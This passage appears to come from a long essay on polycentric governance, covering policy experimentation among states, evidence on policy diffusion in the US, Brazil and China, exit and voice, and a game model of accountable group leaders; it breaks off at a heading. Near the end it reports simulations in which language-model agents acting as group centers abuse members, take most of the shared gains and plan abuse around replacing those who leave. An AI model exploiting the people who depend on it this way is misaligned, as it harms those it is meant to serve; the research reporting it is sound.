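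Finally, not every state adopts the winning policy. If the trials are correlated and measured with error, the best of fifty road policies prevents about 12 deaths a year. If only 40 percent of the states adopt it and the others carry on as before, the average for all the states rises from 10 to 10.8. That gain of 0.8 is still worth having, but it is less than a tenth of the gain of 9 in the simple calculation. The gain would be somewhat larger if the states with the worst policies were the quickest to switch.

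When results are hard to measure, states can learn more if several of them try the same policy. Suppose measurement errors are twice as large as the real differences between policies, and each policy works equally well everywhere. Fifty states that each try a different policy can expect to gain about 1.01*s*. If they try only ten policies, with five states testing each, they can expect to gain about 1.15*s*, because averaging five results removes much of the error. States that act independently are unlikely to divide the policies this way by chance.

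A central authority could arrange it. A larger objection is that these calculations would also hold if one government ran all the trials. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that a central government can try different policies in different regions. Strumpf gives several reasons why central governments seldom do. Some constitutions reserve powers to the regions, voters resist being given the least promising policy, and the center may struggle to monitor many programs at once. A determined government can overcome some of these practical obstacles.

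The better argument for separate governments is that no single authority decides what to try and when to give up. A ministry that runs fifty trials chooses all fifty, so it will leave out any idea its senior officials dislike. It can also suppress a result that embarrasses it, and then, as Soviet geneticists found, no other authority can act on that result.

### Waiting for the neighbors

Governments that can copy each other's successes have a reason to let others go first. Suppose two similar states could each spend $30 million on a trial that has a one in three chance of producing an improvement worth $120 million to each state. A state on its own would expect to gain $40 million, so it would run the trial. But if its neighbor is already running one, its own success matters only when the neighbor's trial fails. The expected gain falls to about $27 million, so the state waits. Yet a second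 trial would be worth about $53 million to the two states together, well above its $30 million cost.

*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) describes this free-rider problem among politicians who want to be reelected. A governor takes the blame if a policy trial fails, but if it succeeds, other governors can copy it without having taken any risk.

Strumpf modeled when a central government would experiment more than separate regional ones. Two regions choose between a safe policy and a new one over two periods, and each sees the other's results, which vary partly by chance. A central government must choose the same policy for both regions, but it considers what both will learn. Strumpf found that the central government experiments more when the new policy's results are similar enough in the two regions. With more regions, the results don't need to be as similar, because each region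 has more neighbors it can wait for to try the policy first.

This similarity is different from the correlation in the calculation above, where the problem was that states tried policies that succeeded or failed together. In Strumpf's model, regions are similar if the same policy works equally well in each of them. Similar regions can learn more from each other's trials, but they also have more reason to wait for another region to run one. Governments would learn most by trying different policies in similar places.

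Strumpf's model also suggests that having more policies to try can reduce free riding. When there are two new policies instead of one, a region learns more by testing the one its neighbor isn't testing, so wanting to use the neighbor's results gives it a reason to try the other policy. In practice there are usually many options, as Elinor Ostrom's argument implies, so the case with a single new policy probably overstates free riding.

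Governments also differ for reasons unrelated to learning. One state lowers its speed limit because its voters are cautious, and another raises it because its voters drive long distances. Neither is waiting for the other's results. The police researchers studied this kind of variation. It is harder to interpret than a deliberate trial, because the states that chose lower limits may already have had safer drivers, but it requires no extra spending. Free riding is therefore most serious where a trial is expensive and worth doing only for what people can learn from it.

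### What a central authority can add

Governments may also choose the wrong policies to try. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013 working paper; revised version published in 2015) models two districts that want somewhat different policies. One might prefer a health reform that relies on markets, and the other a reform that redistributes more. Each district chooses a policy and decides whether to pay for a trial that may improve it. After seeing both results, each can keep its own policy or take its neighbor's.

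The districts would do best together if each moved its trial toward the policy the other prefers, because a success would then be more useful to both. If one trial in three succeeds, and the harm from an unsuitable policy grows with the square of its distance from the ideal, each should move about 22 percent of the way. But districts acting separately never do this in the basic model, and when they are fairly similar they move apart. Each picks a policy its neighbor will dislike, so that the neighbor has to run its own trial. Both end up with policies that suit them less well than their first choices.

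Probably few governors would adopt a policy they dislike just to make it useless to a neighboring state. The result is more convincing as a warning that outsiders may learn little from trials designed only for local needs.

Callander and Harstad then added what they call a clumsy central government. It cannot order anyone to run a trial, but after the results are in, it imposes one of the two policies on both districts. This is wasteful when both have succeeded, since one has to give up a policy that suits it. But because each district may have to live with its neighbor's policy, each has a reason to run a trial and to make its own policy acceptable to both. Callander described such guidance as "exactly what's needed" for the states to work well as laboratories in an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015).

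The working paper supports a narrower conclusion. If the odds and costs are those of the $30 million trial, and the two districts differ enough that both would run trials, the central government does better only if living with the neighbor's preferred policy would cost a district less than $15 million. Leaving the districts alone is always better when at least half of the trials succeed. In an extension to more districts, that threshold falls to one divided by the number of districts. With fifty states, imposing a single policy could help only if fewer than one trial in fifty worked.

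This seems to contradict Strumpf, who found that a larger number of governments favors centralization. But Strumpf measured how much governments experiment, whereas Callander and Harstad measured how well off districts end up, including the loss from making them all adopt the same policy. Many governments can run too few experiments and still do better than they would under one imposed policy.

In Callander and Harstad's model, a payment between states works better than imposed uniformity. Suppose a state that copies its neighbor's successful policy has to pay the neighbor a fee. A state whose own trial succeeds then earns the fee if the neighbor's trial failed, or avoids paying it if the neighbor's trial succeeded. A $10 million fee would add a third of that, about $3.3 million, to the expected value of the second trial, just enough to make it worth its $30 million cost if the two states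 want nearly the same policy. Strumpf proposed a similar transfer, paid by a region that plays safe while its neighbor experiments. If the threat of paying leads both regions to experiment, neither has to pay.

Secrecy can also encourage trials. If a state could get only three-quarters of the benefit by copying, it would have the same reason to run its own trial as it does under the fee. But the fee only moves money between states, while secrecy deprives other states of part of the benefit of a discovery already made. A center that wants more trials should therefore pay for them and require that the results be published. To set the right payment, it would need a fair idea of the trials' cost and chance of success, which it will often lack.

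These models leave out much of the difficulty of measuring and comparing results. Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel addressed this difficulty more directly in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998). In their proposal, local bodies choose their own methods and in return must report their results in a comparable form. The center pools the reports and raises its minimum standards as the best performers show what is possible. A school district could teach reading however it liked, but if it did worse than similar districts, it would have to explain why and say what it would change.

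Jurisdictions can also pool results in less ambitious ways. Bruns (2017), in *Putting Polycentric Governance into Practice*, calls the chance to learn from many experiences a core advantage of polycentric governance, and recommends organizing meetings, workshops and networks where people can share them. The American governors' association has a center that collects and circulates the states' best practices. Such forums cost little, but nobody has to attend, and people who do are more likely to talk about their successes than their failures.

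A center that requires reports can uncover failures too, but it also decides what to measure. If it judges every school by the same reading test, schools will teach to that test, and a fault in the test will mislead them all. The center may also spread a good policy so fast that nobody tries anything else. In terms of the earlier calculation, it would improve measurement and adoption but raise the correlation between future trials. Bruns warns that no set of "best practices" is ideal everywhere. Dorf and Sabel's scheme works best if the center makes local bodies explain poor results without making them all copy the leader.

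### Errors that trial cannot correct

The worst of fifty independent road policies is 2.25*s* below the average, as far below it as the best is above, so it prevents about 1 death a year instead of 10. The people of that state are harmed, while other states learn from the failure. This may be acceptable if the people harmed notice the failure, it stays within their state, and they can recover from it. Brandeis assumed that a state's experiment would not put the rest of the country at risk, but many trials do.

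*Local errors* mainly hurt the people who live under the government that made them. A wider authority needs to make results public and comparable, and to protect people who cannot defend themselves locally, but it does not have to decide which policy is right. The majority in the ice case soundly held that states may not set aside certain essential liberties for the sake of an experiment. One of its examples was press censorship, which would also make it harder to find out that a policy had failed. But the majority overreached in counting Liebmann's right to run his business among these liberties, and later decisions effectively superseded the ruling.

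Even a local error can spread if its effects take too long to appear. Chicago required lead pipes to connect many homes to the water main until Congress banned new ones in 1986. Lead harms children's brains gradually, and parents could not see the harm by comparing their city with the next. If a policy takes twenty years to show its effects and other cities copy it within five, they will all have adopted it before any of them learns whether it was a mistake. A wider authority can pay for long studies that a single city has little reason to fund, and can slow adoption until the results are in.

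*Spilling errors* hurt people outside the government that made them. Learning from neighbors can make these errors worse, because a policy that pushes harm across the boundary looks successful at home. In the 1970s, many American power plants built very tall chimneys. Air quality near the plants improved, but the wind carried sulfur to other states. A state that compared only the readings near its own plants would have concluded that every plant should have tall chimneys. To correct such errors, a wider authority has to measure the harm on both sides of the boundary and be able to make the state that causes it stop or pay.

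The wider authority can cause spillovers too. Vincent Ostrom argued in 1972 that the federal government's efforts to maintain full employment encouraged inflation, which hurt poor people with little bargaining power. He thought local governments could do no more about this than an individual businessman could about rising prices, and that the federal government should compensate the people it had harmed.

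Some errors are *irreversible*. In 1935 scientists working for the sugar industry in Queensland released cane toads, which growers elsewhere had recommended, to eat the beetles damaging the crop. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they multiplied, poisoned native animals that tried to eat them, and spread into other parts of Australia where nobody had agreed to the trial.

When one government's mistake could permanently harm all the others, having more independent governments can increase the danger. Suppose each of fifty governments has a 1 percent chance of making such a mistake. If they decide independently, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one will make it. The others may learn exactly what went wrong, but too late to prevent the harm. A wider authority therefore has to act before any government takes the risk, by requiring permission or a small test in a place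 from which nothing can escape.

Giving that power to one office recreates the problem of a monocentric order, since the office may be wrong. After an entomologist protested, the Australian government banned further releases of the toads, but it lifted the ban within a year. Landau's redundancy can help if several independent bodies must all consent. If three reviewers each wrongly approve one dangerous trial in ten, all three will approve only one in a thousand. But if each also wrongly rejects one safe trial in ten, together they will block about 27 percent of safe trials. That rate would be far too high for road policies but reasonable for releasing a new species.

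Somebody also has to decide, before anyone knows the results, which trials need this treatment. The people who released the toads saw them as a local remedy for beetles.

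## Evidence on whether governments learn from one another

Governments often copy each other's policies for reasons unrelated to whether the policies worked. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024), a primer for students, distinguishes learning from competition and imitation. A state is learning only if evidence about a policy's results affects what it does. It is competing if it cuts a tax to stop businesses moving next door, and imitating if it copies a voter identification law because its governing party passed one elsewhere.

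All three can produce the same pattern, with one state after another adopting the same law. To identify learning, researchers need a measure of how well each policy worked, and they seldom have one for more than a few policies.

### Copying success and copying one's party

The Children's Health Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1997, gives American states money to insure children whose families earn slightly too much to qualify for Medicaid, the main public health insurance program for poor people. Each state designs its own version. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden 2006) compared every pair of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had changed its program to resemble the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programs than failing ones. They also copied states with similar politics, populations and budgets, not just their neighbors.

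This is good evidence of learning, but success mattered more for changes that lowered costs than for changes that raised them. It also mattered more when legislatures made the change than when administrative agencies did. States may therefore learn most readily when the lesson saves them money. The program was also unusually easy to learn from, because every state started at about the same time, with the same purpose, and could count the children it had insured.

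Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, studied smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found signs of learning, competition, imitation and pressure from state governments. Larger cities were more likely to learn and less likely to imitate. But they measured a city's opportunity to learn by how many people in its state already lived under local restrictions. That number measures how popular the restrictions were, not how well they worked, so a city that responded to it may just have been following a trend.

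A much broader study suggests that political parties now have more influence than neighbors over which states copy each other. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) tracked 602 policies across 48 states from the 1950s to 2020. For each state that had not yet adopted a policy, it compared how many of the nearest third of the other states had adopted it with the number expected by chance. If 16 of the other 47 states have a law, about five of the nearest 15 should have it by chance. Five gives a score close to 0, and ten a score close to 1. The study scored three other groups in the same way: states with similar populations and economies, states with similar votes for president, and states with the same party in control of the state government.

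From the 1950s to the 1990s, distance was the best predictor. In the 2010s its coefficient was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for similar votes and 0.64 for the same party in full control. If a state has a 5 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, that chance rises to about 7 percent when its score for distance rises from 0 to 1, and to about 9 percent when its score for party control rises by the same amount.

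Copying one's own party can be a sensible way to learn. A Republican governor may want different things from a Democratic one, so results from other Republican states may be more useful to her. But DellaVigna and Kim found that party control remained almost as strong a predictor after they accounted for how similar voters' opinions were. They also found that, since 1990, when one party has gained control of the governorship and both legislative chambers, the state has become about two percentage points more likely to adopt a law that party favors, relative to laws the other party favors. Between 1950 and 1989, gaining such control made no difference.

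States' decisions about Medicaid, for example, came to follow party lines more closely. States could first join in 1966, and nearly all did so within four years. How a state voted did not predict when it joined. After the 2010 health reform, the federal government offered to pay the full cost of covering more people until 2016, and 90 percent after that. Republican states tended to accept late or not at all, although a larger share of their people would have benefited.

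DellaVigna and Kim used economic research to classify some of the policies as effective or ineffective, and found that party had become more important to the spread of both kinds. They did not test whether the effective ones spread faster, so their results do not show that states ignore evidence altogether. The results do show that a good policy may have trouble spreading from one party's states to the other's. Policies spread faster in the 2000s and 2010s, but this was because more of them reached between 11 and 20 states within ten years, while the share that reached more than 20 did not rise.

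### When a city already has the answer

A government that wants to learn from its neighbors has to find out what they did and decide whether it would work at home. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) studied 30 American cities that didn't have to do either, because they had run their own trials.

Between 2015 and 2019, the cities ran 73 randomized trials with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. In one trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simpler one, then compared how many paid. In 52 of the 73 trials, the city had not sent that kind of message before. The messages were cheap, and city staff had helped design them and dealt with any legal or political objections beforehand. After each trial, the team gave the city a short report and a presentation.

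Even so, the cities went on to use the tested version after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27 percent.

| Type of trial | Share in which the city used the tested version afterwards |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 25% |
| Improvement that could be due to chance | 25% |
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% |
| Changed a message the city already sent | 67% |
| Introduced a new message | 12% |

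The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities kept a message. They were somewhat more likely to keep messages that had produced larger improvements, but with only 73 trials this could be chance, and a sample this small could also hide a moderate effect of good evidence. The gap in adoption between existing and new messages is too big to be explained by chance, and it appears even among trials in the same city. Two new messages had improved results by more than 20 percentage points, and the cities dropped both.

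DellaVigna and colleagues think the main cause is inertia. A city that already sent a letter every month only had to change the wording, but a city that had tried a new letter had to find the staff and money to keep sending it, and in most cases it did not. Forgetting does not seem to have been the main problem, since staff who recalled a result did so correctly in 14 of 15 cases. City employees who had not kept a successful message said it would help most if their leaders made it a priority. They rated stronger evidence and simple reminders among the least helpful changes.

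If the cities had kept every message that worked, the outcomes they were trying to improve, such as the share of fines paid, would have risen by an average of 2.7 percentage points instead of about 0.9.

Evidence from elsewhere can still change policy. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to see study results, and changed their beliefs when they saw them. In one experiment, telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

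About one more municipality in ten acted on the information. This is a useful gain from a short presentation, but reminder letters are among the easiest policies to copy, and they bring in money. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data, the information seemed more persuasive where the municipality already sent taxpayers some kind of message. They caution that this result has another possible explanation, but it agrees with their findings in American cities.

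### China's experiments under one authority

Since the 1980s, the Chinese government has tested many policies in a few places before deciding whether to extend them nationwide. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 official documents to identify 633 such experiments, which 98 central ministries and commissions ran between 1980 and 2020. About 46 percent of the policies never became national. A single hierarchy can therefore test many policies and abandon a large share of them.

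But the trials often gave misleading results. The commission that oversees many of them says the sites should be fairly representative of the country. In 81 percent of the trials, however, the chosen places were richer on average than those left out. In about half of them, the difference was too large to be explained by chance.

Local leaders' career incentives explain much of this. Taking part in a successful experiment was associated with a 22 percent increase in a leader's chance of promotion, while taking part in a failed one brought no such benefit. Ambitious leaders joined more experiments, and they tended to run richer places. Ministries also assigned about 29 percent more experiments to a province when someone who had worked there became minister. Places with recent unrest were less likely to be chosen, presumably because the government did not want to risk making the unrest worse.

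Local leaders also worked harder on a policy during its trial than other leaders did after it became national. Each experiment led a county to spend about 5 percent more in the relevant area, such as farming or education. Counties that received the policy later did not raise their spending in this way.

The central government only partly corrected for these biases, as Wang and Yang show using events unrelated to the policies being tested. For example, some counties received windfalls from land sales because of their terrain and national interest rates. If such a windfall doubled a county's land revenue during an experiment, the policy was 2.9 percentage points more likely to become national policy. Officials seem to have credited the policy with the effects of the extra money.

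On average, a policy's effect on economic growth was 74 percent smaller in the rest of the country than at the trial sites. Some of this drop would probably have occurred even in honest trials, because policies that score well by luck are more likely to be chosen for national rollout. But luck cannot explain why rich sites were chosen or why the trials involved extra spending. Wang and Yang's 2025 article reaches the same main conclusions, that the choice of sites was biased, that the effort made there could not be repeated elsewhere, and that the central government does not fully correct for either problem.

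A reform that began in 2003 shows how the choice of trial sites can mislead. It let some provinces deal directly with county governments on financial matters, bypassing the prefectures in between. The first counties to try it were mostly richer, and they benefited. Poorer counties joined later and did worse than before. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform to every county would have helped some counties and hurt others, with no overall gain. The government never did this. The early results alone would have favored a full extension, and the later trials in poorer counties may have prevented that mistake.

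### Whether experiments need independent governments

These findings show that governments can experiment without being independent. Free riding can lead independent governments to run too few trials, but Wang and Yang suggest that Chinese officials may have run too many because they wanted promotion.

The Chinese system still depended on local governments for ideas. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies through keywords in 3.7 million official documents from 2004 to 2020. About 80 percent first appeared in a local document, and nearly a quarter of these later became national pilots or directives. A new phrase in a document is not always a new policy, so the true share of local ideas may differ. But so large a figure would be hard to explain if Beijing had been the main source.

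Chinese local governments did not learn from one another very well. When the official who had introduced a policy left his post, its adoption rate elsewhere fell by about 40 percent. This suggests that policies spread because officials promoted them rather than because other governments found them on their merits. Cities were also less likely to copy each other if their leaders were rivals of similar age and background. Luo and colleagues give the example of car license plates, which Shanghai auctions and Beijing allocates by lottery.

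Chinese local governments had only delegated power, and after 2013 Beijing took much of it back. Central directives then spread to nearly three times as many prefectures as before, and local governments became twice as likely to copy them word for word. Before 2013, officials who introduced more new policies were more likely to be promoted, but afterwards promotion favored those who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly. New national experiments also fell, from 76 in 2013 to about half that by 2020.

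Luo and colleagues found that industrial policies from China's central government suited local industries 18 to 22 percent less well than local governments' own policies did. Some provinces with little wind, for example, built wind farms that could not pay for themselves. The researchers estimate that such mismatches cost 400 billion yuan in lost output. Central control also helped by spreading policies that rivalry between officials would have blocked, but they estimate that the costs were more than four times as large as this benefit. These estimates depend heavily on how they measured whether a policy suited a place, and other things in Chinese politics also changed after 2013.

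The best argument for independent governments is therefore that they protect variety. A central authority can allow local experiments and learn from them for decades, but it can also end them when its priorities change. American states have more secure powers. They can also refuse a policy if they think it looked good only because the trial was biased, which a Chinese county cannot do once the policy is national. But this freedom also lets them refuse policies that work, as the Medicaid example suggests.

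Independence probably matters more for the people who judge policy trials than for the governments that run them. Local Chinese leaders had reason to make every trial succeed because their superiors rewarded success. Having separate governments would not remove this bias, because an elected governor also wants her program to look good. Evaluators whose careers do not depend on the result could reduce it under either system, provided that policymakers take their findings into account.

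### Whether climate lessons travel

In a 2009 paper for the World Bank and a 2010 article, Elinor Ostrom argued that it was a mistake to wait for a global treaty on climate change and that people should act at many levels. Many economists expected little progress without a global agreement, since everyone benefits from a stable climate whether or not they help to pay for it. Ostrom replied that many measures also bring local benefits. A family that insulates its house saves on heating, and a city that replaces old buses gets cleaner air. People are also more willing to cooperate when they trust each other and can see what others are doing, which is easier in smaller groups. She also argued that acting at many levels would let people learn what worked.

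She acknowledged serious problems, including free riding and *leakage*, which occurs when polluting activities move to places with weaker rules. Her argument about local benefits does not require learning, because insulation lowers a family's bills even if no one else copies it. But her argument about experiments depends on others learning from the results, and evidence from other kinds of policy gives reason to doubt that lessons will spread on their own.

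Schoenefeld notes in *Policy Evaluation in Polycentric Governance Systems* that the Ostroms believed centers of decision would benefit from one another's experience, but also that the effects of any policy depend on local conditions. If conditions matter enough, a policy's success in one place doesn't show whether it will work in another. Schoenefeld favors a middle view, that lessons can transfer between places that are alike in the ways that matter for the policy. To use such a lesson, a government needs to know under what conditions the policy worked as well as how much it achieved.

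Schoenefeld also questions whether governments will look for these lessons without an outside push. The political scientist Richard Rose argued that officials search for lessons elsewhere when they are dissatisfied with what they have. But a dissatisfied official may have no time to search, and a powerful industry may prefer that nobody does. Within a country, a higher authority can require governments to report and compare their results. Schoenefeld points out that such a requirement fits badly with the Ostroms' emphasis on self-organization and may not be possible at all in international climate policy.

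The quality of the available evaluations is another difficulty. In *The evaluation of climate policy*, Huitema, Jordan and colleagues (2011) examined 259 evaluations from Europe and found that the evaluators usually took the policy's official goals for granted. Such an evaluation may be useful to the government that commissioned it but is less useful to one with different goals.

China's trials of carbon permit trading show how hard it can be to apply a lesson widely. They began in 2011 in five cities and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of the country, and the government extended trading nationally in 2021 after a single round of trials. Wang and Yang's general findings suggest that the results in Shanghai or Shenzhen may be a poor guide to how well trading works in poorer provinces with fewer trained inspectors. Wang and Yang did not measure the effect of trading on emissions,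 so their findings justify caution but do not show that the policy failed.

Some climate progress spreads without governments having to learn much. Germany's subsidies for solar power in the 2000s helped manufacturers expand, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent over the 2010s. Other countries could then buy cheap panels without studying German policy. This supports Ostrom's view that one country can act without waiting for the rest, but progress spreads this way only when the improvement can be sold as a product. A better building code or a fairer carbon tax has to spread through officials who understand it.

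### Where learning breaks down

No study follows a large number of policies from first trial to lasting use, so it is hard to be sure where learning fails most often. On this evidence, it fails most often when governments do not adopt others' successful policies or do not keep their own. A shortage of new ideas seems less common, though China's recent history shows that a central government can cause one. Biased measurement is a serious problem in Chinese trials, but American cities had accurate results from their own trials and still lost about two-thirds of the possible benefit.

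Adding more governments would therefore do little to improve learning. Even when trials are independent and exactly measured, the first ten provide most of the gain that fifty would. The American cities could have tripled their gains by keeping everything that worked, without running any more trials. Adding governments may also increase rivalry between officials, which made Chinese cities less willing to copy each other.

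Comparing policies more carefully would help some governments more than others. China could learn much more by choosing trial sites at random and keeping their budgets at normal levels. The Brazilian experiment shows that some officials will act on good information when someone brings it to them. But better information would not have helped the American cities much, since they already had it, and it may not persuade a state government whose party opposes the policy.

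Stronger incentives to copy could do harm. After 2013, Chinese officials had strong incentives to copy central policies and did so even where the policies were unsuitable. Money doesn't always persuade governments to adopt a policy either. Many Republican states turned down federal funds that would have covered nearly all of the cost of expanding Medicaid. It would be safer to reward governments for measured results and let them choose how to achieve them. Someone independent would have to measure the results, because otherwise officials would have the same incentive as those in the Chinese trials to make their own programs look good.

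The American cities suggest an easier remedy, which is to test changes to things a government already does and decide before the trial who will act on the result. This might not raise the adoption rate from 12 to 67 percent, because the trials were not randomly assigned to existing or new messages. It would also favor small changes over large ones. A city can easily reword a letter it already sends, but a new kind of clinic needs a permanent budget and staff, which the city will often have to start looking for before it knows whether the clinic works.

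## How the freedom to leave limits the size of an accountable center

Having more governments may do little to help them learn, but it gives people more places to go. A family that dislikes how its town treats it can move to another, and officials who expect mistreated residents to leave have a reason to treat them well. In a recent mathematical model, this threat restrains the head of a small group more than the head of a large one. Simulations based on the model suggest that the threat may restrain neither leader if newcomers quickly replace the people who leave.

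### Leaving and complaining

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman named two responses to bad treatment. *Exit* means leaving, as when a diner stops going to a restaurant. *Voice* means trying to improve things from within, as when she complains to the manager.

In the book, Hirschman mostly assumed that voice takes time and effort but exit does not. He reconsidered this in a later article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman 1980). A firm that has spent months teaching a supplier to make a specialized part would have to start again with a new supplier, so it may prefer to complain. A business that has built its products around one company's AI model may be in a similar position.

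A complaint also gives a provider more information than a silent departure does. Hirschman's example was day care for small children. Parents found it hard to judge, and providers were still learning how to do it well, so providers needed to hear in detail what was going wrong.

People can free ride on voice, because those who never complain share in whatever the complaints achieve. Hirschman observed that people sometimes find a campaign so rewarding that they stop thinking of it as a burden, but he thought such enthusiasm was unstable.

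### Choosing among towns

Charles Tiebout, who co-wrote the 1961 paper on metropolitan government, had already based a theory of local government on residents' freedom to leave. In *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, Tiebout (1956) replied to economists who saw no market-like way to decide how much to spend on public goods. If a government taxes people according to how much they say they want a park, they will understate their interest and hope to enjoy the park at other people's expense. Tiebout argued that people show what they want by choosing where to live. Parents may pick a town with good schools, and golfers one with a municipal course.

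Tiebout's theory makes strong assumptions. It assumes that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so no job ties them to one place. It also assumes that one town's services do not affect other towns, and that each town has a best size, at which its services cost the least per resident. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose them. In Tiebout's example, a town of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach. If it has 600 yards, it cannot double its population and offer the same services, because it would then need 1,000 yards.

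People in this model sort themselves among towns, but the towns don't change in response, because Tiebout treated taxes and services as fixed. The model therefore explains how people with different tastes can each get what they want, but not how they can stop an official from mistreating them. Tiebout added in a footnote that a city manager whose taxes are higher than those of similar towns will lose his job, partly because anyone can compare the public accounts. But somebody has to dismiss him, which is an exercise of voice rather than exit.

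Tiebout conceded that real people know less and move less easily than his theory requires. But *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of over 500 households, suggests that an informed minority of movers can create enough competition to benefit everyone.

More seriously, a family can move only if another town will take it. Tiebout suggested that towns could keep their populations steady through zoning laws and "implicit agreements among realtors". The same methods helped keep Black families out of white suburbs, which took away much of their freedom to leave.

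### Why a large group can spare a member

In Tiebout's model, a fixed resource such as a beach limits the size of a town. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) derives another limit on size from how much a leader loses when someone leaves.

In the model, each person can stay alone or join a group led by a *center*, who is also a member. The *m* members of a group equally share a fixed cost *κ* each round, such as the rent on a boat, while a person alone pays all of it. Members other than the center also lose *ℓ* because they give up control over their own decisions. The center can abuse a member by taking an amount *d* from him every round, and nobody can leave until *L* rounds have passed.

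Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set *κ* at 1, *ℓ* at 0.6, *d* at 0.4 and *L* at five rounds. After each round, the game has a 99 percent chance of continuing.

With these figures, the smallest workable group has three members. In a group of two, each member saves 0.5 on the shared cost, less than the 0.6 he loses by giving up control. In a group of three he saves about 0.67, so joining is worthwhile if the center behaves well. In general, the group size *m* must be at least *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*), which is 2.5 here.

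The group must be small enough that the center would lose more from a member's departure than it would gain by abusing that member. By abusing one member for five rounds, the center can expect to gain about 1.96, allowing for the chance that the game ends early. If the member then leaves for good, the center bears a larger share of the cost in each of the roughly 95 later rounds it can expect. In a group of seven, its share rises from 1/7 to 1/6, for a total loss of about 2.26, which is more than it gained. In a group of eight, the loss is only about 1.70, so the center benefits from the abuse. In a group of thirty, the loss is about 0.11.

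The largest accountable group, meaning one whose center has no incentive to abuse anyone, therefore has seven members. In general, a group is accountable if

*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδᴸ* / [*d*(1 − *δᴸ*)],

where *α* is the chance that abuse leads the victim to leave, and *δ* is the chance that the game continues after each round. The center cannot get around the limit by abusing several members at once, because each departure makes the group smaller and the next departure more expensive.

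Sharing a cost among more people makes a group more attractive to join, but it also makes each member easier to do without.

### How many centers thirty people need

Suppose everyone must belong to a group that is both worth joining and accountable. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove that *n* people can form *q* such groups if and only if *q* is a whole number between *n* divided by the maximum size and *n* divided by the minimum size. With fewer groups, at least one would be too large, and with more, at least one would be too small. Otherwise, each group can start with the minimum number of people, and the rest can join whichever groups still have room.

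Thirty people in groups of three to seven need at least five centers and can have at most ten. A population larger than the largest accountable group needs more than one center.

The answer changes a good deal if leaving becomes harder. The table applies the same formulas to two changes, separately and together.

| Conditions | Largest accountable group | Centers for 30 people |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse always leads to departure; lock-in of 5 rounds | 7 | 5 to 10 |
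| Abuse leads to departure a quarter of the time | 4 | 8 to 10 |
| Lock-in of 20 rounds | 3 | exactly 10 |
| Both changes | 2 | no number works |

Departures might be rare because victims do not notice the abuse, or because they notice it but stay. A longer lock-in gives the center more time to profit before anyone can leave. If departures are rarer and the lock-in is longer, the largest accountable group has two members, but nobody gains by joining a group smaller than three. With the longer lock-in alone, thirty people can just fit into ten accountable groups of three, but a thirty-first would have no accountable group to join.

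These results describe a stylized model and are not estimates for any real order. In the model, the maximum size of a center does not depend on the population, so a city of a million people would need at least 142,858 centers, and nobody should try to create that many in practice.

The result also depends on what a center gets from its members. In the model, a member the center treats well only helps it cover a fixed cost. By contrast, a phone company that earns $10 a month from each customer loses $10 a month when one leaves, whether it has a thousand customers or a million, so the threat of leaving could restrain it at any size. To apply the model to a real organization, we would first need to know how much the organization loses when one person leaves.

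Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments by Chávez and colleagues (2023) with Chilean fishers, who frequently formed a single coalition when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more, much smaller coalitions. This fits the idea that large groups depend on abuse being easy to see. But fishers also have reason to worry about one another cheating, so the result is weak evidence about leaders.

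### Thirty language models

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had language models play the game. They ran ten simulations, each with thirty GPT-6 Luna agents instructed to maximize their own payoffs. Five simulations began with one agent in charge of all the others, and five with every agent independent. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds. If a center abused a member, that member had to leave at the end of the period.

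The researchers counted a period as polycentric if at least two groups had three to seven members. By this test, 117 of the 200 periods were polycentric, including many from each kind of start. The test is lenient, because agents spent only slightly more than a quarter of their time in groups of that size, and such a group could still have an abusive center. Groups repeatedly grew, some to 14 members, lost the members their centers abused, and formed again.

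By sharing costs, the agents saved money overall, but the centers took nearly all of the savings. When the agents began independent, centers took 91.9 percent of the gains. When one agent began in charge, centers took 104.4 percent, so the other members were collectively worse off than if they had stayed alone. These members came out ahead in all five simulations that began with independent agents and behind in four of the five that began with one agent in charge, though ten simulations are too few to say exactly how much the starting arrangement matters.

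The theory predicts that centers of small groups will behave well, but it assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves. In the simulations, centers could attract new members, and agents who had left could later regain the option to return. Some centers explicitly counted on this when they decided to abuse someone.

In the model, a departure deters abuse by the center only if the place stays empty long enough. If a newcomer fills it after one period, the center of a group of three loses only about 0.78 from the departure, well below the 1.96 it gained from the abuse. To deter the abuse, the place would have to stay empty for three periods in a group of three and for about forty in a group of seven, though the simulations lasted only 20 periods.

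Hirschman had described a similar problem among firms. If unhappy customers keep switching between equally bad suppliers, each supplier may gain customers as fast as it loses them, and may not learn that people are unhappy.

The agents also could not warn one another about how a center had treated them, so newcomers often joined without knowing its record. People who can talk to one another might do better, because a center with a bad reputation would find it harder to replace the members it drives away.

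### Many centers that behave alike

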